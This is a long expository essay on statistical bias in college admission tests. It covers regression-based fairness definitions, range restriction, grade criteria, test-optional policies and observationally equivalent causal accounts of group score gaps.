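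Small samples are one reason studies miss differences in slope. In 406 validity studies published between 1954 and 1969, the median sample was 68 people. Even large studies may be unable to detect these differences. One compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers, and the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that a study of this design had about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To reach the conventional 80%, it would have needed about 90,000 white workers, 32,000 Black workers and much more reliable ratings.

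For intercepts, Aguinis and colleagues worked through a case with a reliability of 0.80, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average scores and no true intercept bias. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would report bias 11.7% of the time with 250 people and 45.8% of the time with 1,500. They attribute the second figure to "chance alone", which can't be right, because false alarms due to chance don't become more common as samples grow. The larger sample is better at detecting a real difference between groups among people with the same *observed* score, which follows from Kelley's formula. The finding is false only as a claim about error-free scores. A college that uses observed scores would still overpredict one group's grades.

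In a follow-up, *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2024), Aguinis and Culpepper reanalysed the College Board's records. They compared 29,734 Black students with 304,372 white students in 247 college cohorts, and 35,681 Latino students with 308,818 white students in 264 cohorts. For each cohort they fitted one regression line for both groups, then lines with different intercepts, then lines with different intercepts and slopes. The model with different intercepts and slopes was best in every cohort by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity.

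A result this consistent across cohorts is surprising, since they averaged only about 120 Black students and sampling error should have produced a few exceptions. The criterion also ranks models without showing how many grade points separate the lines. The predictor was an equal mix of high school GPA and three SAT sections, so the result does not isolate bias in the SAT.

The other side of this dispute has stressed the size of the prediction errors. In 2022 Jeffrey Dahlke and Paul Sackett reanalysed earlier results with a measure of that size, and concluded that predictive bias is small and mostly consists of overpredicting minority students' grades. Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett had proposed this measure as a complement to significance tests but then used it as the standard for judging bias. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because separate lines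 for each group may fit better in every cohort while differing very little.

In a related exchange, Christopher Berry and colleagues reported in 2020 that ability tests often *under*predict the performance of Hispanic job applicants. Berry later co-wrote *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2023), which questioned that finding. It drew on 119 studies of a single test battery and concluded that tests overpredict Hispanic applicants' performance, though the result depends on the statistical corrections used.

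The direction of the prediction error can change so easily because it depends on estimates of the gap in scores, the gap in performance and the correlation between scores and performance. Suppose that the correlation is 0.5 and the groups differ by 0.40 standard deviations in performance. With a score gap of 0.76, the figure Sackett and colleagues used, the predicted performance gap is 0.38, so the test slightly overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance. With the 0.83 that Berry's team had used, the predicted gap is about 0.42, and the test underpredicts that group's performance. Much of the argument was therefore about whether to correct the score gap for range restriction, the narrowing of differences that occurs when researchers can study only the people an employer hired.

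### Unequal mistakes from an invariant test

Suppose now that a college wants every applicant whose ability is above some level, and admits everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It will make mistakes, and one might expect a test with measurement invariance to spread them evenly. Borsboom and colleagues proved that it does not. They considered four rates:

- sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants whom the college admits;
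- specificity, the share of unsuitable applicants whom it rejects;
- positive predictive value, the share of admitted applicants who are suitable;
- negative predictive value, the share of rejected applicants who are unsuitable.

If the groups differ in average ability but not in spread, the group with the higher average has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value. Several colleagues the researchers asked had expected measurement invariance to make all four rates equal across groups.

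In the paper's numerical example, a test measures ability equally well in both groups, but the college that uses it wrongly rejects a larger share of suitable applicants from the lower group. Every applicant is suitable, but some have an ability of 1 and others 2. In both groups, an applicant at 1 has a 16% chance of scoring below the cutoff by bad luck, and an applicant at 2 has a 2% chance. In the lower group, 80% of applicants are at 1, so the college wrongly rejects 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 13%. In the higher group, only 20% are at 1, so it wrongly rejects about 5%. The rates differ because suitable members of the lower group are more often close to the cutoff, where measurement errors are more likely to lead to rejection.

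Borsboom and colleagues also simulated two groups of equal size that differ by one standard deviation in ability, with a college that admits the top 5% or the top 25%. Sensitivity consistently differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive value differed by as much as 20 points when the test was unreliable. They warn that a test can be less reliable among a college's applicants than in the general population, because people apply to colleges that suit their scores, so applicants to the same college resemble one another. Better questions near the cutoff would reduce the problem for both groups.

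The college could also use Kelley's formula and treat the 600 from group 0 as a 547. This would improve its estimates of ability, but it would rank one applicant below another with the same score because of group membership. Howard Wainer, a statistician whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, accepts such adjustments in a medical diagnosis but not in selection, because "contests must be as fair as possible". Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they note that leaving the scores unadjusted also has a drawback. If more of the students admitted from a minority later fail, other people may take this as support for their prejudices.

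In practice, analysts compute these rates using grades instead of ability. Sanchez (2025) did this in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a study for ACT, which produces the SAT's main competitor. Sanchez followed 4,711 students at ten public colleges in one southern state and predicted whether each would average a C or better in the first year. The study compared ordinary logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an outcome, with a machine learning model that combines many small decision trees and gives under-represented groups more weight in training.

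Among students who would not reach a C average, several of the models wrongly predicted success less often for Black students than for white students, and less often for students from poor families than for those from rich ones. This matches the higher specificity that Borsboom and colleagues derived for the lower-scoring group, so it could occur even if the test is unbiased. Sanchez classes the lower rate as a disadvantage, because a mistaken prediction of success helps an applicant.

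Sanchez concluded that the ordinary regressions were generally fairer than the machine learning model. Both were 83% accurate overall. For Black students, accuracy was 69.4% with regression and 67.6% with machine learning, but the test data included only 173 Black students, so this is a difference of three people. Sanchez also chose not to use different cutoffs for different groups, as some fairness methods require, partly because of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against considering race in admissions.

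The regression coefficients give more direct evidence about overprediction. With high school grades as the only academic predictor, Black students' odds of a C average were about 36% lower than those of white students with the same grades, sex, family income and kind of school. When Sanchez added ACT scores, the gap fell to about 27%. Both estimates are imprecise, but the change is in the direction we would expect from Linn and Werts's argument about omitted predictors.

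### Matching people on the test's own score

Test makers look for measurement bias mainly by checking single questions for differential item functioning, and they commonly match people on total score in place of ability. For a test of 40 questions, a common procedure works like this:

1. The analyst counts each person's correct answers.
2. The analyst sorts people into bands with the same total, such as everyone with 30 correct answers.
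3. Within each band, the analyst compares the groups on one question. If 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 answer it correctly, the odds are 70 to 30 and 60 to 40, and the ratio of the odds is about 1.56.
4. The analyst averages these ratios over the bands. A result near 1 means that the question works alike in both groups.
5. Reviewers read the questions with unusual ratios and decide whether something irrelevant to the subject explains them. The analyst may also drop those questions from the total and repeat the comparison.

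Comparing people with the same total score is a sensible way to find an odd question, but it uses the test itself as the proxy for ability. Among people who score 30 out of 40, both groups average 30 correct answers, so the differences between the groups over the 40 questions must add up to zero. If one question favours group 1 by 10 percentage points, the other 39 together must favour group 0 by 10 points. An equal disadvantage on every question therefore goes unnoticed, because the procedure matches members of group 0 with less able members of group 1.

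In an early case that Cleary recounts, Cleary and Thomas Hilton looked for Preliminary SAT questions on which one group did unexpectedly well or badly, given its results on the other questions. They found no such bias, and added that any discrimination would be mostly in the test as a whole.

Because total scores contain error, people with the same total from groups with different averages also differ somewhat in ability, as the two students who scored 600 did. A fair question that tracks ability more closely than most can therefore appear to favour the higher-scoring group.

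Using an outside criterion such as grades avoids this circularity but can also miss bias. *Biased test items and differential validity* (1982) describes two groups of identical ability who take a profoundly biased test. The correlation between scores and the criterion was nearly the same in both groups, and a standard study would have detected the difference about as rarely as it finds one where none exists. Subtracting the same number of points from everyone in a group leaves the correlation within that group unchanged. Comparing the heights of the regression lines would reveal such a penalty if the groups were equally able. But in the linear example the groups differ in ability, and a penalty of 43 points makes the lines coincide.

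### Ability as a cause and ability as a summary

Measurement invariance assumes that θ exists and has one value for each person. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defended a strong version of this assumption in 2004. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in test results. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, whether or not temperature predicts anything of interest. Likewise, a correlation with grades is not part of what makes an algebra test valid, although it may be evidence about the test.

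This view supports preferring measurement invariance. Borsboom and colleagues point out that predictive invariance depends on which outcome the researcher picks and when it is measured, so the same test could pass with first-year grades and fail with final-year grades. Measurement invariance concerns only the attribute at the time of the test, which is a good reason to use it when deciding whether to repair a test. An admissions office still needs forecasts, though, and has to check them even if the test is invariant.

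Other psychologists doubt that a general ability of this kind causes anything. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in their 2016 process overlap theory that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. In this theory, general ability is a summary of performance across tests, much as a price index summarises prices without causing them. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and that two tests each add up 60 of them, with 36 in common. The two scores will correlate at 36/60 = 0.6, although no general ability causes the correlation.

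If ability is a summary of several skills, the arrow θ → R in the causal graph must be replaced by arrows from each skill to the score. People with the same ability can then have different skills. Suppose a college defines mathematical ability as the average of algebra and geometry. Members of group 1 typically have 60 in algebra and 40 in geometry, and members of group 0 have the reverse, so both groups average 50. A test that gives algebra 70% of the weight will produce an average of 54 for group 1 and 46 for group 0, even if every question measures its own skill perfectly. The test is biased by the definition of measurement invariance, and the bias comes from the weights. The college would have to decide how much algebra should count. If its courses rely on algebra as much as the test does, the scores could still predict grades equally well for both groups.

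## What later grades measure and whose grades are seen

A grade point average also combines different skills, and nobody decides how much each one counts. Each grade is one instructor's judgement of a student's work in one course, and two students with the same GPA may have taken no course in common. Testers usually predict first-year GPA because nearly every enrolled student has one by the end of the year. But Stemler (2012) points out in *What Should University Admissions Tests Predict?* that it is unclear what first-year GPA is supposed to indicate when students study such different subjects.

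Ability at entry affects grades, but so do effort, course choice, grading standards, teaching, money and health. A student who works night shifts to pay the rent, or who falls ill before final examinations, will probably earn lower grades than an equally able classmate. Like the study habits discussed earlier, any of these other causes that differs between groups can produce a gap in grades that ability does not explain.

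### Separating the causes of grades

Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, compared how ability and conscientiousness relate to college grades. They used data from Project TALENT, which gave 59 tests and a set of personality scales to more than 300,000 American high school students in 1960. About 36,000 of them later earned a bachelor's degree and reported their college grades in a follow-up survey. General mental ability, estimated without the general knowledge tests, correlated at 0.32 with college GPA. Among equally able students, those who rated themselves one standard deviation higher on conscientiousness (tidiness and maturity) had GPAs 0.13 standard deviations higher on average.

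Ability, conscientiousness and high school grades together accounted for about 21% of the variation in college GPA. Correcting for unreliable grades and for the narrower range of people who finish college raises this to 27%, so most of the variation came from something else.

The study also describes high school grades as a mediator through which ability and conscientiousness affect college grades. Its regressions cannot establish this, since high school grades may predict college grades only because the same knowledge and study habits produce both.

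Among students of equal general ability, those who did better on a test of mechanical reasoning had slightly lower college grades (partial correlation −0.14). This looks like an effect of course choice, since mechanical skill is unlikely to lower grades directly. Students with more mechanical skill may have chosen engineering, where instructors may have graded more strictly. Alternatively, the result may reflect a difference between men's and women's grades.

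Departments have long differed in how generously they grade. Hoyt (1965), in *The Relationship Between College Grades and Adult Achievement*, described a 1937 study of University of Nebraska graduates who became teachers. Even those whom school superintendents rated as poor had college grades four points above the university's average, which Hoyt attributed to generous grading of education students. In 2009, Christopher Berry and Paul Sackett used more than five million grades from 168,000 students to measure how course choice affects prediction. SAT scores and high school grades explained 30% to 40% less of the variation in GPA than in individual course grades.

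Course choice does not fully explain why women tend to earn better grades than their scores predict. In 1992 Howard Wainer and Linda Steinberg compared men and women who had taken the same kind of first-year mathematics course and received the same grade. The women had scored about 33 points lower on the SAT mathematics section. Darlington's product definition makes the same comparison, and noisy grades alone can produce such a gap. But when Wainer and Steinberg predicted grades from scores, women also earned better grades than men with the same scores. Noise in the scores would have the opposite effect, because it leads to overprediction for the lower-scoring group. Either the test underestimated women's mathematical ability, or something else, such as more regular study, raised their grades.

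Teaching is hard to separate from ability because students usually choose their instructors. The economists Scott Carrell and James West avoided this problem in a 2010 study of the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did best in an introductory course tended to have students who did worse in the more advanced courses that followed. So a high first-year grade can partly reflect teaching that helps students with one exam but prepares them less well for later courses.

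### Thorndike's warning about the criterion

In the 1971 article that introduced his definition of fair selection, quoted by Hutchinson and Mitchell, Robert Thorndike admitted that the discussion up to that point was "clearly oversimplified". It had assumed that the available criterion was a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Cleary's, Darlington's and Thorndike's definitions can show that a test is fair only if this assumption holds.

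A criterion is relevant if it measures what the institution wants from its students. Stemler searched the websites of 250 leading American colleges for lists of the skills they aim to teach, and found lists at about a third of them. Among the liberal arts colleges with a list, 73% named writing, 68% intercultural literacy and 59% ethical reasoning. First-year GPA measures these skills indirectly at best.

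Hoyt reviewed 46 studies of life after college and concluded that grades had little or no relation to adult accomplishment. An exception was AT&T, where 45% of employees who had graduated in the top third of their class earned salaries in the top third, compared with about 25% of those from the bottom third. Hoyt suspected that the company may have looked at transcripts when it set starting salaries, which would have created the correlation. Most of the studies were small and covered only graduates, so they may have missed weak relationships, but they give little reason to treat GPA as a measure of general success.

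Random errors in grades undermined Darlington's product definition. They matter less for Cleary's definition, because they average out among students with the same test score, but bias in the grades is a problem for both.

### When grades carry the same bias as the test

The eight applicants from the beginning show that a bias shared by test scores and grades can go completely undetected. Subtracting 100 points from each score and 0.5 from each GPA in group 1 gives exactly the four rows of group 0.

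Suppose the two groups are equally able at mathematics, which the college wants to measure, but members of group 0 are still learning English and read the questions more slowly, both on the admission test and in college examinations. The entire gap in scores would be measurement bias, and so would the entire gap in grades. Yet the test passes Cleary's check, because one regression line fits both groups. Slower reading lowers group 0's grades by half a grade point for every 100 points it takes off their test scores, which matches the slope of the line.

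If grades are more biased than the test, the check is misleading. Suppose bias lowers group 0's test scores by 100 points and its grades by 0.7. The line for group 1 would then overpredict group 0's grades by 0.2, so the test would seem to favour the group it penalises. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise this as a possible explanation for the overprediction of Black students' grades, remarking that the SAT may be biased "but less so than the GPA". We cannot distinguish this explanation from errors in the scores or omitted predictors using only records of group, score and GPA.

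A mathematics examination in the students' first language could reveal the bias, because it would not depend on reading English. Giving extra reading time to randomly chosen students would also help. If slow reading is the problem, the extra time should raise group 0's results more than group 1's.

A different objection applies even if grades record students' work accurately. Hicks (2026) argues in *The SAT as a proxy debate over reparations* that success in college is a product of social policy, because American school funding depends on house prices and many poor children are badly nourished. If Hicks is right, college success has unjust causes. Test scores may still predict it accurately, and a college could respond to a poor forecast by offering extra teaching.

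Hicks also applies a 2016 theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose each score is an accurate probability of graduating, in both groups. Then, unless the groups graduate at equal rates or the prediction is perfect, their average scores must differ among future graduates, among future non-graduates, or both. The theorem takes the graduation rates as given, so it doesn't show what causes them.

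### Students whose grades nobody sees

A college has grades only for the students it admitted who also chose to enrol. Because colleges choose applicants for their scores and other merits rather than at random, the relation between scores and grades among these students differs from what it would be among all applicants.

Suppose nine applicants each have a different combination of three possible test scores and three levels of other merit, such as recommendation letters. Each step up in either one raises GPA by half a point. The table shows the GPA each applicant would earn.

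| Other merits | Score 500 | Score 600 | Score 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.0 (rejected) | 2.5 (rejected) | 3.0 |
| Fair | 2.5 (rejected) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Among all nine applicants, average GPA rises from 2.5 at a score of 500 to 3.5 at 700, and the correlation between score and GPA is 0.71. The college admits the six applicants it expects to reach 3.0. Among those six, average GPA rises only from 3.0 to 3.5, so each 100 points seems to be worth a quarter of a grade point instead of a half, and the correlation falls to 0.50. The only student admitted with a 500 has strong letters and earns a 3.0, rather than the 2.5 that the score alone would predict.

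If the three strongest applicants then choose a more famous college, the three who enrol all earn 3.0. Their scores range from 500 to 700, so the scores don't predict grades among these students. An official looking only at them might conclude that the test is useless, even though the college had used it to help choose them.

Researchers try to undo this effect with corrections for range restriction. The simplest one applies when the college selected on the score alone:

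corrected r = r × u / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)].

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. The formula assumes that grades rise with scores along a straight line and vary equally around that line at every score. If the college had admitted every applicant who scored at least 600, regardless of their letters, the correlation among admitted students would have been 0.52, and the formula would have given the correct value of 0.71.

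In the table, however, the college also used the letters. The standard deviation of scores is 82 points among applicants and 75 among those admitted, so u is about 1.10 and the corrected correlation is only 0.53. Cucina and colleagues say they use a multivariate correction instead because this one tends to correct too little. The multivariate method reconstructs the missing correlations from the relations among many variables in an unselected population. It would recover 0.71 here if the analyst had recorded both scores and letters, but it can't adjust for a letter that nobody rated.

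These corrections also extend a pattern from the admitted students to people unlike them. Project TALENT provided an unusually good basis for a correction because it had tested hundreds of thousands of pupils who never finished college. But the corrected figure still depends on the assumption that the line fitted to graduates would also describe these pupils' grades.

### Scores and grades at the most selective colleges

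In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) analysed 14,620 students who entered several of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. ("Ivy-Plus" means the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford.) They predicted first-year GPA from SAT or ACT scores and high school GPA, holding constant the college, year of entry, sex, race, family income and several other characteristics.

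An extra 100 SAT points predicted a first-year GPA about 0.11 higher, while a full extra point of high school GPA predicted one about 0.10 higher. Comparing only students from the same high school raised the second estimate to 0.15, which suggests that differences in grading standards between schools had hidden some of the information in high school GPA. Many applicants to these colleges also have grades near the maximum of 4.0, so their grades do little to distinguish them.

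Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that data on enrolled students may be misleading, since someone admitted with a low score probably had other strengths. They argue that the comparison between scores and high school grades is still sound if those strengths are related to both in the same way. This assumption is reasonable but hard to check without the rejected applicants' grades.

The study also reports that test scores "exhibit no calibration bias", meaning that they do not underpredict the grades of disadvantaged students. The scores did overpredict grades for some of these students. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from underrepresented minorities had GPAs 0.11 lower than other students, about the difference that 100 SAT points would predict. Friedman and colleagues consider this gap small. The lack of underprediction counts against the idea that the test misses ability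 which later shows up in college grades. But Friedman and colleagues expect such ability to show up because students are then "judged in a system without such bias", which would not be true if grades shared the test's bias.

Selection may also have contributed to the gap. Before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, colleges could consider race in admissions, so two students with the same score may have needed different strengths elsewhere in their applications. Linn and Hastings give the example of recommendation letters. The test for bias assumes that those other strengths relate to scores in the same way in every group.

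### Why better predictions changed few decisions

A test can predict grades well and still add little to the quality of an admitted class. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy at a competitive American school. They had grades for the 2,159 applicants who attended, and used each student's average grade in two required first-semester courses, economics and statistics, as the outcome.

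Past GPA alone explained 8% of the variation in these grades. Adding scores on the GRE, the test for graduate admission, raised the figure to 31%. The researchers then simulated a school that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades, using models with more information about each applicant:

| Information besides the GRE | Variation explained without GRE | With GRE | Gain in the admitted class's average grade |
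|---|---|---|---|
| Past GPA and strength of undergraduate college | 18% | 35% | 0.05 |
| The same, plus transcripts, letters, résumés and essays | 24% | 35% | 0.03 |

For the second row, language models extracted 396 measures from the application files, such as whether someone had taken microeconomics and how strongly a referee praised their quantitative skills. Some of these overlapped with what the GRE measures, so the test added less information.

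The gains are small partly because most changes in a forecast do not cross the cutoff. If the school admits people with a predicted grade of at least 3.5, an applicant whose forecast rises from 3.0 to 3.2 is still rejected. Those who do cross the cutoff are mostly close to it, so they replace people with similar prospects. Gaebler and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain when grades and predictions follow normal distributions:

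gain = σ × (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × k.

σ is the standard deviation of grades, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations between predicted and actual grades with and without the test, and k depends on how selective the school is. Explained variation is the *square* of the correlation, so going from 18% to 35% raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.59. For a school that admits 20%, k is 1.4. If grades had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gain would be 0.3 × 0.16 × 1.4, or about 0.07 points, which is of the same order as the simulated result. At a 5% admission rate k is 2.1, so the gain would be half as large again if the other terms stayed the same.

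The study describes the decisions as relatively stable because fewer than 14% of them changed in the simpler model. That percentage is of all applicants, including the many whom either policy would reject. Half of the changes are new admissions, which amount to about 6.7% of all applicants, or a third of the places in the class. The people who gain those places would earn about 0.15 grade points more, on average, than the people who lose them. The choice of policy therefore has little effect on the school's average grade, but it determines whether many applicants are admitted.

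About five-sixths of the applicants never attended, so Gaebler and colleagues estimated their grades from the rest of their applications. They argue that hidden differences between these applicants and enrolled students are probably limited, because their data predict the school's admission decisions very accurately. This is only partly reassuring, because the few decisions they could not predict could depend on something that also affects grades. The researchers found similar results when they used only enrolled students, and when they used applicants with at least a 10% chance of being admitted and enrolling. They also caution that scores may matter more for college applicants, many of whom have near-perfect high school grades, and that admissions officers without statistical models may struggle to use the rest of the file as effectively as a model does.

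### Three claims in the dispute over test requirements

People debating whether to require tests often conflate the claims that scores predict grades, that ability causes grades, and that a requirement would change who succeeds. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

To study prediction, an analyst needs only scores, later grades and a defensible way to handle missing grades. An especially good design would admit some students without looking at their scores and then follow all of them. Findings differ on whether tests or high school grades predict better. The executive director of FairTest, an organisation that campaigns against heavy use of admission tests, told Higher Ed Dive that high school grades are far more indicative. Friedman and colleagues found that test scores predict better at Ivy-Plus colleges, but they cite a study of Chicago public school pupils in which high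 school grades predicted college completion much better. They note that tests seem to predict better at more selective colleges, so both sides may be right about the students they have in mind.

Testing whether ability causes grades requires a change in ability, like the algebra lessons imagined earlier. Remedial teaching is a real example. The University of California, San Diego gives new students a mathematics placement exam and sends those with large gaps to a remedial course. Students just below the cutoff are nearly as able as students just above it, but only those below it get the extra teaching. If they earned better grades than the students just above the cutoff in later courses that both groups take, this would be good evidence that improving mathematical knowledge improves grades, at least for students near the cutoff.

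A test requirement also affects who applies, so the simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, which keeps the applicants fixed, cannot show the requirement's full effect on who succeeds. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates after tests became optional. Those colleges did enrol more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly students from poorer families and those whose parents had not been to college. At a private Midwestern university described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, applications rose 26% and became more diverse, but the mix of enrolled students did not change. A mathematical study by Garg, Li and Monachou, summarised in INFORMS's *New Research Finds That Dropping SAT and ACT Requirements May Improve Access* (2026), shows that dropping a test can improve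 both diversity and academic merit or worsen both, because the college loses information but gains applicants.

The ideal experiment would randomly assign some colleges to require a test. The next best design compares colleges that changed their policy with similar colleges that did not, over the same years. The recent return of test requirements could eventually allow this comparison. The Washington Times (2026) reported that all eight Ivy League universities had restored the requirement or were about to, although only 161 of 2,247 American colleges would require scores for the 2026–2027 application cycle. Most of the evidence so far comes from colleges that stopped requiring tests.

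The University of California (UC) is the largest case. It stopped using the SAT and ACT for students entering from 2021, against the advice of its own task force, which had warned that first-year grades and retention might fall. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that average first-year grades have risen since then. The UC Office of the President's *Report on Retention and Graduation Rates* (2026) shows that a record 93% of first-year students now return. Yet about 3,000 current and former UC professors signed open letters in 2026 asking for the tests back, because they see more students with weak mathematics and writing.

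The placement results in UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) support their concern about mathematics. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of new students who placed below high school level grew nearly thirtyfold, and by 2025 they made up about one in eight new students. These students had taken more mathematics than UC requires and earned high grades. So their high school grades were a poor guide to their mathematical knowledge, and a test of the same material might have identified many of them.

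None of this isolates the effect of dropping the tests. The San Diego workgroup lists three other changes from the same years: the pandemic, more generous high school grading, and more admissions from under-resourced schools. The UC Office of the President's *Admission Outcomes and First- and Second-Year Performance of Freshman Cohorts* (2025) also warns that the pandemic affected every class it covers that was admitted without scores. Rising college grades are also hard to interpret, because instructors may have graded more leniently or given students more help.

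The same UC study found that high school GPA has become a better predictor of first-year grades since UC dropped the tests. It raises the possibility that admissions officers now give high school GPA more weight. A change in who is admitted could by itself produce some of the improvement. Suppose "other merits" in the table of nine applicants means high school grades. When the college selects on both test scores and high school grades, each step up in high school grades appears to add a quarter of a grade point among admitted students. If the college ignores scores and admits everyone with fair or strong high school grades, the same step adds half a point, although high school grades are no more informative than before.

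UC's Academic Senate is due to recommend a policy on tests by June 2027 (*Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu*). If the tests return, requiring them at some campuses a year or two before others would provide the comparison that was missing when every campus dropped them at once, during a pandemic.

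## Two causal accounts that produce the same data

Slow reading can lower both test scores and grades, so a college that compares the two may see nothing wrong. The problem is more general. The data in the running linear example also fit a second explanation, in which the groups are equally able and the whole gap is bias, and a college can't tell from records of group, score and GPA which explanation is right.

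In the first account, group is linked to ability, and ability alone drives scores and grades:

θ = 0.4A + noise

R = 0.8θ + noise

Y = 0.6θ + noise

In the second account, ability has no connection with group. To keep it apart from θ, call it K. Group now acts directly on both scores and grades:

R = 0.32A + 0.733K + error

Y = 0.24A + 0.550K + error

The causal graph for this account has four arrows: A → R, A → Y, K → R and K → Y. All the variables are again in standard-deviation units, and the errors are independent of everything else.

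The first account gave correlations of 0.32 between group and score, 0.24 between group and grades, and 0.48 between score and grades. In the second account, the first two are simply the coefficients on A, because nothing else in the equations is related to group. Scores and grades correlate partly because both depend on group and partly because both depend on ability:

ρ(RY) = 0.32 × 0.24 + 0.733 × 0.550 = 0.077 + 0.403 = 0.48

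The two accounts agree because the second is the first with its terms regrouped. In the first account, ability has a part that goes with group and a part that does not, so θ = 0.4A + 0.917K. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.32A + 0.733K, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.24A + 0.550K. Each student therefore has the same score and the same GPA under both accounts, so a larger sample or a better statistic would not help distinguish between them.

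The two accounts also predict the same grades. If one student from each group scores 600, both accounts predict that the student from group 1 will earn grades 0.19 standard deviations higher. But they differ on which student is more able. In the first account, the student from group 1 is more able by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the second, the student from group 0 is more able by about 0.5, because that student scored 600 despite a 64-point handicap. A college that only wants to predict grades can ignore this difference, but one that wants the most able applicants would make different choices under the two accounts.

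Anastasi warned that a score cannot show what caused the behaviour it reflects. We cannot even tell from these records whether the groups differ in ability.

### Accounts in between and beyond

Many other accounts fit equally well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the general rule for the questions of a test. Add any amount to the difference in ability between the groups, then subtract from each question's direct group effect the same amount times how strongly that question reflects ability. The answers people give will have exactly the same distribution as before. Applied to the linear example, the rule gives accounts such as these:

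| Score gap from ability | Score gap from direct effect | GPA gap from ability | GPA gap from direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 points | −32 points | 0.72 SD | −0.24 SD |
| 64 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0.48 |

The second row shows the first account, and the last row shows the second account. In the top row, the test is biased *against* the group that scores higher on it. The bias is proportional, meaning that the direct effects on scores and grades are always in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the same ratio as ability's effects on them.

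### What more tests can reveal

With only one test and one GPA, the first account can hardly fail to fit the data, because it has three coefficients to fit three correlations. Adding a third measure, such as a geometry test, raises the number of correlations to six but the number of coefficients only to four, so the account makes predictions that could be wrong.

Suppose the geometry test correlates with ability at 0.7. An analyst doesn't need to know this in advance. Within a group, the covariance of two measures is the product of the degrees to which each varies with ability. If the covariances are 0.403 for admission score and GPA, 0.470 for admission score and geometry, and 0.353 for GPA and geometry, then the degree for the admission test is the square root of 0.403 × 0.470 / 0.353, or about 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.55 for GPA and 0.64 for geometry. Subtracting the same number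 of points from everyone in a group would not change these figures.

If group affects the measures only through ability, the gaps must be proportional to these figures. The admission test has a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, so the geometry test should have a gap of 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.73, or about 0.56. If the geometry gap is instead 0.20, ability cannot account for all three gaps. Group must then act directly on at least one of the measures, but the analyst can't tell which.

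VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, proved a general version of this rule. If an outside variable relates to a set of measures only through one underlying trait, it must relate to each measure in proportion to how strongly that measure reflects the trait. They built a significance test on this result and tried it on a five-question scale of life satisfaction, with death in the next four years as the outside variable. On four of the questions, people who gave more satisfied answers had a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. On the fifth, which asks whether people would change anything if they lived their lives over, the difference was only 2%. With answers from 12,135 people, the test firmly rejected the idea that a single trait, life satisfaction, accounts for the link with mortality, even though the five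 answers correlate well enough to look like measures of one trait.

Bias would pass this test if it were exactly proportional. Suppose a college gave a hundred tests, and group membership directly affected each score in proportion to how strongly that test reflected ability. The gaps would look just as they would if the groups differed in ability. Lubke, Dolan and colleagues show in *On the relationship between sources of within- and between-group differences* that if a set of tests has no measurement bias, the differences within groups and between them must have common sources. The converse does not hold, because proportional bias can look like a common source.

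Slow reading would probably not produce such a bias, since it should lower scores more on a test full of word problems than on one made up of equations, even if both reflect mathematical ability equally well. A more likely cause is something that affects everything a student does. Suppose members of group 0 live far from the college, get up at five and are tired in every examination. Their results might fall roughly as they would if the students knew less mathematics. But if ability means the skill a student can use on the day of the test, tiredness has arguably lowered ability itself. The more closely a bias resembles a difference in ability, the more the dispute depends on what the test's makers mean by "ability".

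### Assumptions that break the tie

With at least three measures, an analyst can work out how strongly each reflects ability. If one of them is also known to be unbiased, the analyst can tell which account is correct. For example, if the geometry test has no direct group effect, its gap will be 56 points under the first account (on a scale with a standard deviation of 100), 28 points if ability explains half the gap, and zero under the second. The analyst can use that gap to find the matching row of the table, which gives the bias in the admission test and in the grades. This makes the geometry test an anchor, so the analyst needs independent grounds for believing it is unbiased.

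Without a trusted measure, the analyst can assume that most measures are unbiased. Chen and colleagues choose the account whose direct effects have the smallest total absolute size. They prove that this recovers the truth under conditions that hold, for instance, when more than half of a test's questions are fair and all the questions reflect ability equally. When bias is proportional, however, this rule always selects the second row of the table, where the total is zero, so the analyst would conclude that the test is unbiased even if the second account were true.

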